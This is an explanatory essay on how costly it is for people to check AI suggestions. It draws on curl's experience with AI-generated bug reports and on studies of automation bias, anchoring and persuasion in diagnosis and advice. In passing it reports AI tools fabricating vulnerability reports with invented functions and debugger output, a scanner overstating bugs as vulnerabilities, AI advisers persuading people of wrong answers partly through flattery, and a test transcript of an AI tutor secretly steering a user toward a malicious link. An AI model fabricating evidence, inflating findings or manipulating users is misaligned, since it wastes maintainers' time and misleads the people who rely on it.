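In software security, a single suggestion can take several people hours to check. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure* (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations, so a serious flaw could affect almost anyone.

From 2019, curl paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) through the HackerOne platform. According to the news site LWN, the rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real, but that this had dropped to one in 20 or 30.

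Many of the new reports were AI-generated fabrications. One example in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen, with invented debugger output as proof.

A doctor can dismiss a box around a fold at a glance, but to check a security report, someone at curl had to search the code and try to reproduce the crash. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes for up to three hours, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, so even at 1.5 hours per report, the team spent about 30 hours for every real vulnerability. Some of its seven members may have had only three hours a week for curl.

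AI tools could already do much better work. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg's praise for a long list of potential issues that Joshua Rogers had found with AI-assisted tools. Most were small bugs, and perhaps one or two were security flaws. Stenberg had already made 22 fixes, and Willison counted 49 completed changes to curl that credited the list.

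The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project also moved its reporting to the code-hosting site GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complained that GitHub sent whole reports by email and gave the team no way to publish invalid ones. On 1 March, the project returned to HackerOne but did not bring back the rewards.

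### Accurate reports in overwhelming numbers

The fabrications did not come back. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, about where it had been before the surge in AI reports. Ending the rewards probably helped, but AI models were also improving at the time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

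The number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level, and by May the team was receiving more than one a day on average. On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived in 24 hours. Stenberg noted in a weekly email to curl's followers that 18 reports used to be two months' worth.

Better reports meant more work for the curl team. In the first half of 2025, two reports a week at a hit rate of 5% produced one real vulnerability about every ten weeks. By May 2026, seven a week at 15–16% produced about one a week. For each real vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory that explains it. The value formula includes only the cost of checking, so this work must be subtracted from V. V was often small, because every vulnerability found in curl over the previous few years was of low or medium severity. The last one rated high was from October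 2023.

In July 2026, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg had announced the break in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and described the results in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The team reviewed waiting contributions, returned to neglected parts of the program and filled gaps in the documentation. They also took time off and felt greatly relieved. No emergency occurred, though Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The month gives some idea of what checking reports had displaced, which an estimate of hours per report leaves out.

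The curl team could not ignore the reports indefinitely. That autumn, it released a version a few weeks early because one report had revealed what Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), called "a rather significant flaw". Even minor vulnerabilities are hard to dismiss. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

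Instead, since 26 October, the team has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg did not expect this to reduce the work per report, but hoped that more people would share it. Attackers can also read about a flaw before there is a fix, a risk the team accepts only for minor flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly proved to be less than high severity.

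### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities

A few days later, curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source software for security problems. On 5 November, the team received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg published the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that posed no security risk worth listing. Three were not bugs. The last report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

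The hit rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as hits and 91% if any real bug does. The choice also changes how the scanner's reports compare with the others curl received in 2026.

| | OSS Scanner | Other reports in 2026 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 11% | 15–16% |
| Ordinary bugs | 80% | 43% |
| Either | 91% | 58–59% |

The scanner did worse than the average report by the strict standard but much better by the loose one. Stenberg concluded that its findings were of high quality but that it was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The team had also recently made the strict standard stricter by treating far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

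An ordinary bug is still worth fixing, but many of these were theoretical. Stenberg observed that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, while users report problems they have had. A count that treats all 41 real problems as hits is therefore a poor measure of their total value.

The wrong label also does harm, because a claimed vulnerability goes ahead of other work. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the spring. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post with later updates, reports Stenberg's amusement at a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted only one. Rogers's list had also consisted mostly of minor bugs, but Stenberg described it as a list of potential issues and was delighted with it.

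### Correct reports that add nothing

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at any reports submitted after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors in the book concerned. Readers with AI tools were sending reports faster than he could read them. When he sampled recent reports at random, the vast majority described errors that other people had already submitted.

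A repeated report can be correct and still have a V of zero. If ten readers report the same misprint, all ten reports are correct but only the first is useful, so the hit rate for usefulness is 10%. That rate falls further as more people run the same tools on the same book. Better tools might make this worse, because they are more likely to find the same errors.

Knuth insists on checking every report himself, so he can't spread the work as curl does. The updated lists should mean fewer reports for him to check, because readers can see whether an error is already known before writing to him. Curl's move to public reports may have a similar effect. Its team had also been getting detailed duplicates when most reports were private and researchers could not see each other's.

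### What makes checking expensive

Good evidence in a bug report shortens only part of the check. In *"ignore the slop"* (2026), Stenberg praised AI-written reports for often including a reproducer, which is code that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, and now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer can quickly show that a bug is real, but the team still has to decide whether the bug endangers anyone, which depends on how people use curl. Many reports involve sequences of options that no real application is likely to use.

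This may be why Stenberg wrote in his October 2026 slides that higher-quality reports take more time. Each now takes "hours to days", mostly to understand the report and judge its importance, since the fix is usually quick. Reviewers can dismiss a fabricated report once they find that the function does not exist, but when a bug is real and obscure, they still face the harder question of how much it matters.

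Stenberg says the reports also run to hundreds of lines of convoluted, often repetitive explanation, even for simple problems. He prefers that a person first explain the problem briefly and then attach the rest. By contrast, the box in a colonoscopy shows only a location.

Accepting a suggestion can burden people who never saw it. Young and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of colonoscopy trials in which the share of patients who qualified for more frequent follow-up rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with the software. The extra follow-up is worthwhile if the additional adenomas would have become cancers, and one simulation for the United States found that the software would prevent 7,194 cancers a year and save $290 million. But if most of those adenomas would have stayed harmless, patients undergo more examinations for little benefit. A new entry in the CVE catalogue similarly makes work for everyone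 who uses the affected software. Stenberg objects to listing flaws that almost nobody could trigger, because the whole world then has to respond to a listing that protects no one.

Whoever produces the suggestions may pay very little of the cost of checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost $36 to check. Contrast Security sells security products and has an interest in the comparison, but even a three-minute check would cost about 40 times as much as generating the finding.

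A hospital that buys detection software also pays for the time its doctors spend on false alerts, so it has a reason to prefer a system that produces fewer of them. Curl's reporters had no similar reason to limit false reports. They could generate a report with little effort, label it critical and hope for a reward. HackerOne lowered the reputation of people who sent invalid reports, but those people could open new accounts. Stenberg considered a submission fee, refundable for valid reports, but thought it too hostile for an open project.

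OSS Scanner removed the financial incentive to exaggerate, and Anthropic paid for the scan, but the curl team still had to sort the results. Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to soften the impact. About two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still had no fix. He wrote that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

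## Whether people can tell good suggestions from bad ones

The curl team could quickly reject a report about a function that did not exist, but it often struggled to judge how much an obscure bug mattered. These judgments differ in demonstrability, which is how easily people can recognize a correct answer once someone proposes it. When demonstrability is low, people may not be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones even after a long and careful check.

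### Demonstrability

The idea comes from research on groups. When a group works on a puzzle with a neat solution, one member who finds the answer is often enough, because the others see that it is right and adopt it. When the question is a matter of judgment, the majority may overrule the one member who is right. In 1986, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis listed four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer:

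1. The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. The members without the answer know enough to recognise it.
4. The member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The conditions also apply to an AI's answers. A suggested fix for a failing software test comes close to meeting all four, since the programmer can apply the fix and run the test again, although a pass shows only that the fix removed the fault the test checks for. A forecast of next year's inflation can't meet them, because the information needed to check it doesn't exist yet. Many medical judgments fall in between. A radiologist who looks at a region the AI has marked may see an obvious tumour, or a faint shadow that only a biopsy can explain.

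Demonstrability also depends on who is checking. A chemist may see at once that a suggested reaction would work, while a lay reader can only judge how convincing it sounds.

Wrong answers can be easier to spot than right ones. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out hidden rules, alone or in groups of four. The groups recognised correct rules about as well as the second-best of four individuals, but they rejected implausible rules as well as the best individual. One counterexample rules out a proposed rule, while a right rule and a wrong one may both fit every example so far.

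It is less clear how often people demonstrate their answers. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that researchers often credit a group's success to members who have the right answer showing the others how to solve the problem, but that researchers have rarely observed groups at work. An AI can write out a demonstration every time, but it can also write a convincing one for a wrong answer.

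### Is checking easier than finding?

People who argue for using a usually wrong assistant often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is true of some problems. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a few seconds. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. This belief, written as P ≠ NP, is still unproved. It also concerns only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so we can't infer from it whether a forecast or a diagnosis can be.

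The assumption that people can tell good suggestions from bad ones is weakest for claims that something is absent. A radiologist can check a claim that there is a tumour in a particular spot by examining that spot, but checking that a scan shows no tumour means searching the whole image, which is the original task. Similarly, writing a working program may be easier than establishing that someone else's program has no security flaws. So an AI assistant's suggestions are easier to check when they point to a specific problem than when they say there are none.

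For the user, the relevant comparison is between checking a suggestion and finding the same answer unaided. A programmer may need days to find a flaw that takes half an hour to confirm. In the Contrast Security example, findings take far more effort to check than to generate, but a machine generates them and a person checks them. The example therefore doesn't show that checking a flaw is harder for a person than finding it.

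A check can also be quick and unreliable, so time saved is only part of the question.

### Hints on hard questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested how well people use suggestions from a model that is unsure of its answer. Its 1,886 questions ranged from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. The researchers then gave lay people the questions on which the model was least confident. Some answered unaided, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

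On the 122 questions in the final test, the model's most frequent answer was right 37.7% of the time. People were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% of the time with the two suggestions. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but people who had them beat the model alone by only about two right answers in 366.

Most of the improvement came from questions that the model had got right.

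| | Unaided | With suggestions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 |

The 5.3-point gain is too small to rule out chance. "Wrong" here means that the model's most frequent answer was wrong, so one of the two suggestions on the screen could still be right. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the model too much. But the difference between the two gains is uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13 points).

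The adoption rates are more worrying. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If these are rough values of s and f, they differ by 0.16, compared with 0.78 for Anna. A programmer with these rates would lose 17 minutes per suggestion with Clara's assistant and would need a hit rate of 27% to break even. The comparison is approximate because people could adopt either suggestion, and Xu and colleagues did not record a first answer from the people who saw them.

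When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions usually still answered incorrectly. They were right 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one.

### When a hint is cheap to verify

Xu and colleagues then read through the questions to see where suggestions had helped. They proposed that a suggestion helps when checking it takes less effort than reaching one's own answer did. Many of the questions where suggestions helped were about a long story. A reader can easily miss the relevant detail in thousands of words, but can find it quickly after a suggestion points to it. Suggestions that were nearly right also helped, because people could see what was wrong and correct it.

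Suggestions did harm on some questions that nothing in the text could settle, such as which caption best suited a cartoon. They also did harm on tedious logic problems, even though these had demonstrable answers. A careful person could solve them alone, but some people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut because working through the steps was too much trouble.

People didn't always accept correct suggestions either. On 44 questions, the usual unaided answer was wrong and one of the two suggestions was right. Most people accepted the right suggestion on 24 of these questions and missed it on the other 20. On some of those 20, they seem to have made up their minds while reading the text. On others, the right answer was listed second and people favoured the first.

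This explanation fits the examples, but Xu and colleagues developed it after seeing the results. To test it directly, researchers could give people the same suggestion with an easy way to check it and with a hard one.

One experiment broke each question into smaller ones to make the answers easier to check. The model answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the results. This seemed to help when a question consisted of separate facts to look up. Accuracy on those questions rose from 45% to 55%, although there were only 20 of them. The method failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly steering a user towards a malicious link, but the model broke the question into ten smaller ones about gardening and didn't include any about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

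### Advisers that are always wrong

People who can't judge a single suggestion may still be able to learn how far to trust its source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The questions were deceptive enough that participants in the first two experiments got only 49% right.

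Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

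| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsure people, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Unsure people, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Confident people, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Confident people, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

"Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure about the last question, and about 40% would have switched answers just by guessing. In the third, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

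Without feedback, people did not learn which adviser to trust. After advice from an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, 48% of confident people still gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% when the adviser had been right all four times. That difference could easily be chance. Participants had read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

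With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%, so people did learn, but less than they could have. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Yet unsure people who had just watched the adviser fail four times still sided with it 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

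Feedback also harmed some people's judgment. The 67% are people who gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record was wrong for the first time. In signal detection terms, feedback changed how strict people were with each adviser, but there is little sign that it improved their discrimination between right and wrong answers. In the first experiment, the adviser's last answer was right for about half the participants. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy on that question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after.

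Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

### Arguments and bare answers

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line hint, with an answer but no reasons, instead of a conversation. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations. With feedback, 25% of people followed the hint on the last question if earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. A good record made hints and conversations more persuasive by similar amounts, so conversations were probably more persuasive because of their arguments rather than a growing bond with the adviser.

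The arguments did carry some information about who was right. These are the shares of people without feedback who gave in when they disagreed with the adviser in the first four rounds:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

People given only a hint were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. After a conversation, they accepted right answers 33 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But conversation made them more likely to accept both, which is a problem when the adviser is usually wrong. If the same rates held for an assistant with a hit rate of 10%, then over 100 disagreements people would accept about 6 more right answers and about 14 more wrong ones after conversation than after hints.

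In the pooled experiments of Jones and colleagues, the advantage of arguing for the truth rose from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer to 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Someone with firm knowledge can check a false argument against it. But people were rarely that confident, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

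In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants. Human advisers won 65% of final disagreements when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI won 78% when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that may be due to chance. People may have found the human advisers' false arguments easier to see through. Even when arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. These errors may be why a good track record helped human advisers so little.

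Participants who said they knew more about a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no better at resisting the AI adviser. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better at resisting it. Flattery was the AI tactic most consistently linked with success, although the study can't show that flattery caused it.

These experiments tested people under difficult conditions. The AI was trying to persuade them, whereas an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend its mistakes. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in a single session. The results are better evidence that people fail to notice an AI's poor track record than of how often they will accept a typical wrong suggestion.

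Feedback is also patchy in real work. A programmer who runs a test learns the result within seconds. A radiologist who accepts an alert will usually find out whether the patient had cancer, but one who rejects an alert may not find out for years, if ever. When feedback works this way, people learn about the bad suggestions they accepted but not the good ones they rejected.

### Telling people the hit rate

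*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling people an AI's hit rate, which they may not be able to work out for themselves. It used transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. In the main experiment, 545 people each read five transcripts and guessed which contestant was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and told half of the participants its hit rate. The table shows people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's guesses.

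| AI's hit rate | Hit rate hidden | Hit rate disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.1% → 25.5% | 25.5% → 25.1% |
| 40% | 39.8% → 37.5% | 41.8% → 44.0% |
| 60% | 37.4% → 47.9% | 36.2% → 46.2% |

The weakest AI made people less accurate when they did not know its hit rate, and made almost no difference when they did. On average, people expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Telling users of the weakest AI that its real hit rate was 20% reduced how often they switched their answers, from 21.5% of transcripts to 13.6%.

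Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a recovery of people's own ability. But both groups finished at about 25%, so the evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The informed group had started lower, before being told anything, and so had fewer right answers to lose. Some people also kept switching needlessly after disclosure. A random guess among three contestants is right a third of the time, so people had little reason ever to switch to an AI with a hit rate of 20%.

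Telling people the hit rate made no clear difference with the best AI, which was right 60% of the time, as they already expected. So disclosure seems to matter most when an assistant is worse than its users assume, which will often be the case when it is usually wrong.

General warnings seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false statements from AI systems. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. But in work by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people spot errors in three kinds of task, probably because the descriptions showed them which answers to check.

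### What explanations add

Attempts to make answers demonstrable by explaining them have had mostly disappointing results. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a meta-study in which, in most experiments, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People also rated the explained answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

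An explanation that only persuades can still improve results if the assistant is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy may rise simply because people accept more of the AI's answers, with no improvement in their ability to tell which are right. With a low hit rate, the same effect does harm. If an explanation raises s and f by the same amount d, the value of a suggestion changes by:

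change in value = d × (p × V − (1 − p) × L)

An explanation might make Clara 10 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion. With her figures (V of 100 minutes and L of 40), she would then gain 3 minutes per suggestion if the assistant were right half the time. At a hit rate of 10%, she would lose 2.6 minutes per suggestion, most of her 3.2-minute gain. The explanation would help her only if the hit rate were above 29%. Experiments with a mostly accurate AI may therefore make explanations look more useful than they would be with an assistant that is usually wrong.

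Links to sources have worked better. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its answer contained a visible inconsistency. A source gives people an easy way to check a claim. Even a reader who doesn't know the subject can see that two contradictory statements can't both be true.

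## How wrong suggestions pull judgment off course

A wrong number can influence people even when they mean to ignore it. An assistant's silence can lead them to overlook a problem, and a ready answer can stop them from looking into a question themselves. The false acceptance rate misses much of this harm, and the formula for the value of checking assumes that people who reject a bad suggestion lose only the time they spent on it.

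### Anchoring

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, one of which is insufficient adjustment. A homeowner who sees an estimate of 300 euros for a repair may think it too high and lower it until it seems plausible. If anything from 150 to 250 euros seems plausible, the homeowner stops at 250, whereas someone who started from 100 would stop at 150.

The other explanation is selective recall. To judge whether 300 euros could be right, the homeowner thinks of reasons the repair might be expensive, such as old pipes or weekend rates. Those reasons are still in mind when the homeowner makes an estimate, while reasons for a low price are not. If the problem is insufficient adjustment, more effort should help, because a careful person keeps adjusting. If the problem is selective recall, more effort may do little unless the person deliberately looks for reasons the number is wrong.

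Even a meaningless number can skew judgment. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes research by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one experiment, participants rolled two dice to get the number themselves.

Anchoring is harder to measure because an AI's estimate usually contains some information, so moving towards it a little is reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning that participants moved about halfway to the AI's answer. They moved towards it whether the advice would improve their own assessment or make it worse. In the earlier repair example, a homeowner who moved halfway to a usually wrong adviser's estimate did worse on average than one who ignored it.

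*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measured the harm in tasks where the answer is either right or wrong. In an art task for non-experts, the AI gave misleading advice on five questions and correct advice on 19. The misleading advice lowered accuracy on those five questions from 51% to 34%. In a similar test with dermatology professionals, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%.

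When the AI was wrong, the professionals kept 85% of their right answers, compared with 67% for the art participants. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, the professionals switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art participants. If both groups got half of 100 cases right alone, and these rates held for an assistant with a 10% hit rate, the art participants would correct 1.5 mistakes and give up 15 right answers. The professionals would correct 0.5 and give up 6.7. The professionals' caution would more than halve the net loss, but they would still do better without the assistant.

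In the art task, people who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them were probably reluctant to take any advice, rather than good at spotting bad advice.

### Acting on a false prompt

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back because the software marked her scan. In an omission error, the person misses something because the software did not flag it.

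Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating themselves.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggested rating right | Suggested rating wrong |
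|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they probably overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how the radiologists would have done alone, and part of each gap may come from the correct suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the ten correct ratings at the start served to make the system credible. An assistant that is usually wrong would not get such a good start. In a more recent study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

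Advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

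Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six patients, but the errors concerned only three. If the errors affected only the diagnoses of those three, the share of correct top diagnoses for them was about 29 percentage points lower with the flawed set, twice the overall difference. The trial had no group without AI, so some of this difference may again reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

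Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training had not fully protected them from the AI's errors, but help with individual cases may work better. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on evaluations by three other models. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

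### Missing what the machine did not flag

An assistant's hit rate covers only the suggestions it makes, but the absence of a suggestion can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same scans with commercial AI software.

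Readers' median sensitivity on 14 cancers that the AI software missed fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. But readers did better with the software on 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, correctly passing 39% of them, up from 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these healthy cases, in which the software displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six readers wrongly marked something on this scan without the AI, but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

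The readers may simply have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and passed more healthy women. Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that they searched less thoroughly, since their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in the cancers the software missed (0.44, down from 0.47).

Even when most of an assistant's alerts are wrong, people have good reason to trust it when it gives no alert, though it may still miss many cases. Only 14.5% of the alerts from the sepsis program described earlier were right. But just 399 of the 27,469 hospital stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a doctor who learns to doubt the alerts will also learn that a patient without one is sepsis-free 98.5% of the time. Much of that accuracy is due to sepsis being rare, since a doctor who assumed that nobody had it would be right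 96.7% of the time. The program gave no alert in 38% of the stays with sepsis.

The harm done when software fails to flag a cancer can cancel out the benefit of its correct alerts. Suppose software flags 80 of 100 cancers and misses 20. If readers' sensitivity on those 20 drops by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British study, they find 6.4 fewer cancers. The alerts then have to raise readers' sensitivity on the other 80 by eight percentage points to make up the loss.

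The problem may extend beyond images. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people checking the results of research papers. Those with AI assistance did no better on any measure and detected fewer major errors.

### How free advice can lead to worse decisions

Advice can also do harm even if it contains no errors. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a perfectly rational person who gets advice from an AI without effort, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. The person knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Decision quality here means the benefit of the final action, excluding any effort the person saves by investigating less.

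In the main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for a patient with a severe condition, 1 for a patient at low risk, and −3 for a third type of patient, whom it harms. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor can investigate as much or as little as they like, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes. The AI identifies severe cases perfectly but does not distinguish between the other two types.

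The table applies the model to 1,000 patients.

| Type of patient | Number | Value of treating each | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Should not have treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |

The total benefit to patients falls from 364 to 300, or by 17.6%, even though the AI never makes a mistake. Without the AI, the doctor investigates largely because a patient might be severe, and finds many low-risk patients along the way. The AI removes that reason to investigate the other 900 patients. Treatment would help one in three of them a little and seriously harm the rest. The possible gain no longer justifies finding out which ones it would help, so the doctor treats none of them.

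The doctor is better off, because investigating had taken effort equivalent to a loss of 244. After subtracting that effort, the result improves from 120 to 300. The patients lose, and they don't benefit from the doctor's saved effort, so whether the AI did harm depends on whose interests count. Chen and colleagues also construct a case, with a different formula for the effort of getting information, in which the overall result gets worse even after counting the effort saved.

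### Why two possibilities are safe

Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice can't lower average decision quality when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy. Suppose a doctor investigates until the chance of illness falls to 10% or rises to 80%. If the AI's advice leaves the chance between these limits, the doctor keeps investigating and stops at the same limits as before. If the advice moves the chance past one of them, the doctor stops at once, but is already more certain than they would have been after investigating without advice.

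With three possibilities, there is more than one question to answer. In the treatment example, the AI shows whether a patient's case is severe, but not whether treatment would harm patients whose cases are not severe. Its answer to the first question makes the second no longer worth the effort of answering.

The proof assumes that people can investigate a little at a time and that investigating costs less as they become surer. If the only way to investigate is an expensive test that gives a certain answer, free advice can do harm even with two possibilities. A doctor who thinks illness is 50% likely might order the test and always be right. If an AI's advice raises that estimate to 95%, the doctor might skip the test and be wrong one time in 20.

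### When better advice makes decisions worse

As advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better. In a hypothetical example, an AI tells a doctor whether some patients' conditions are severe and gives no advice about the rest. As the AI covers more patients, the total benefit falls steadily from 364 to 300.

Now suppose the AI improves and reveals the exact type of a growing share of patients. The total benefit rises again and eventually reaches 600, the highest possible. It passes the original 364 when that share reaches about 21%. Until then, the advice discourages the doctor from investigating and doesn't provide enough information to make up for the lost investigation.

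Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some advice could lower decision quality. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can do harm, because people are then more likely to use it in place of their own research.

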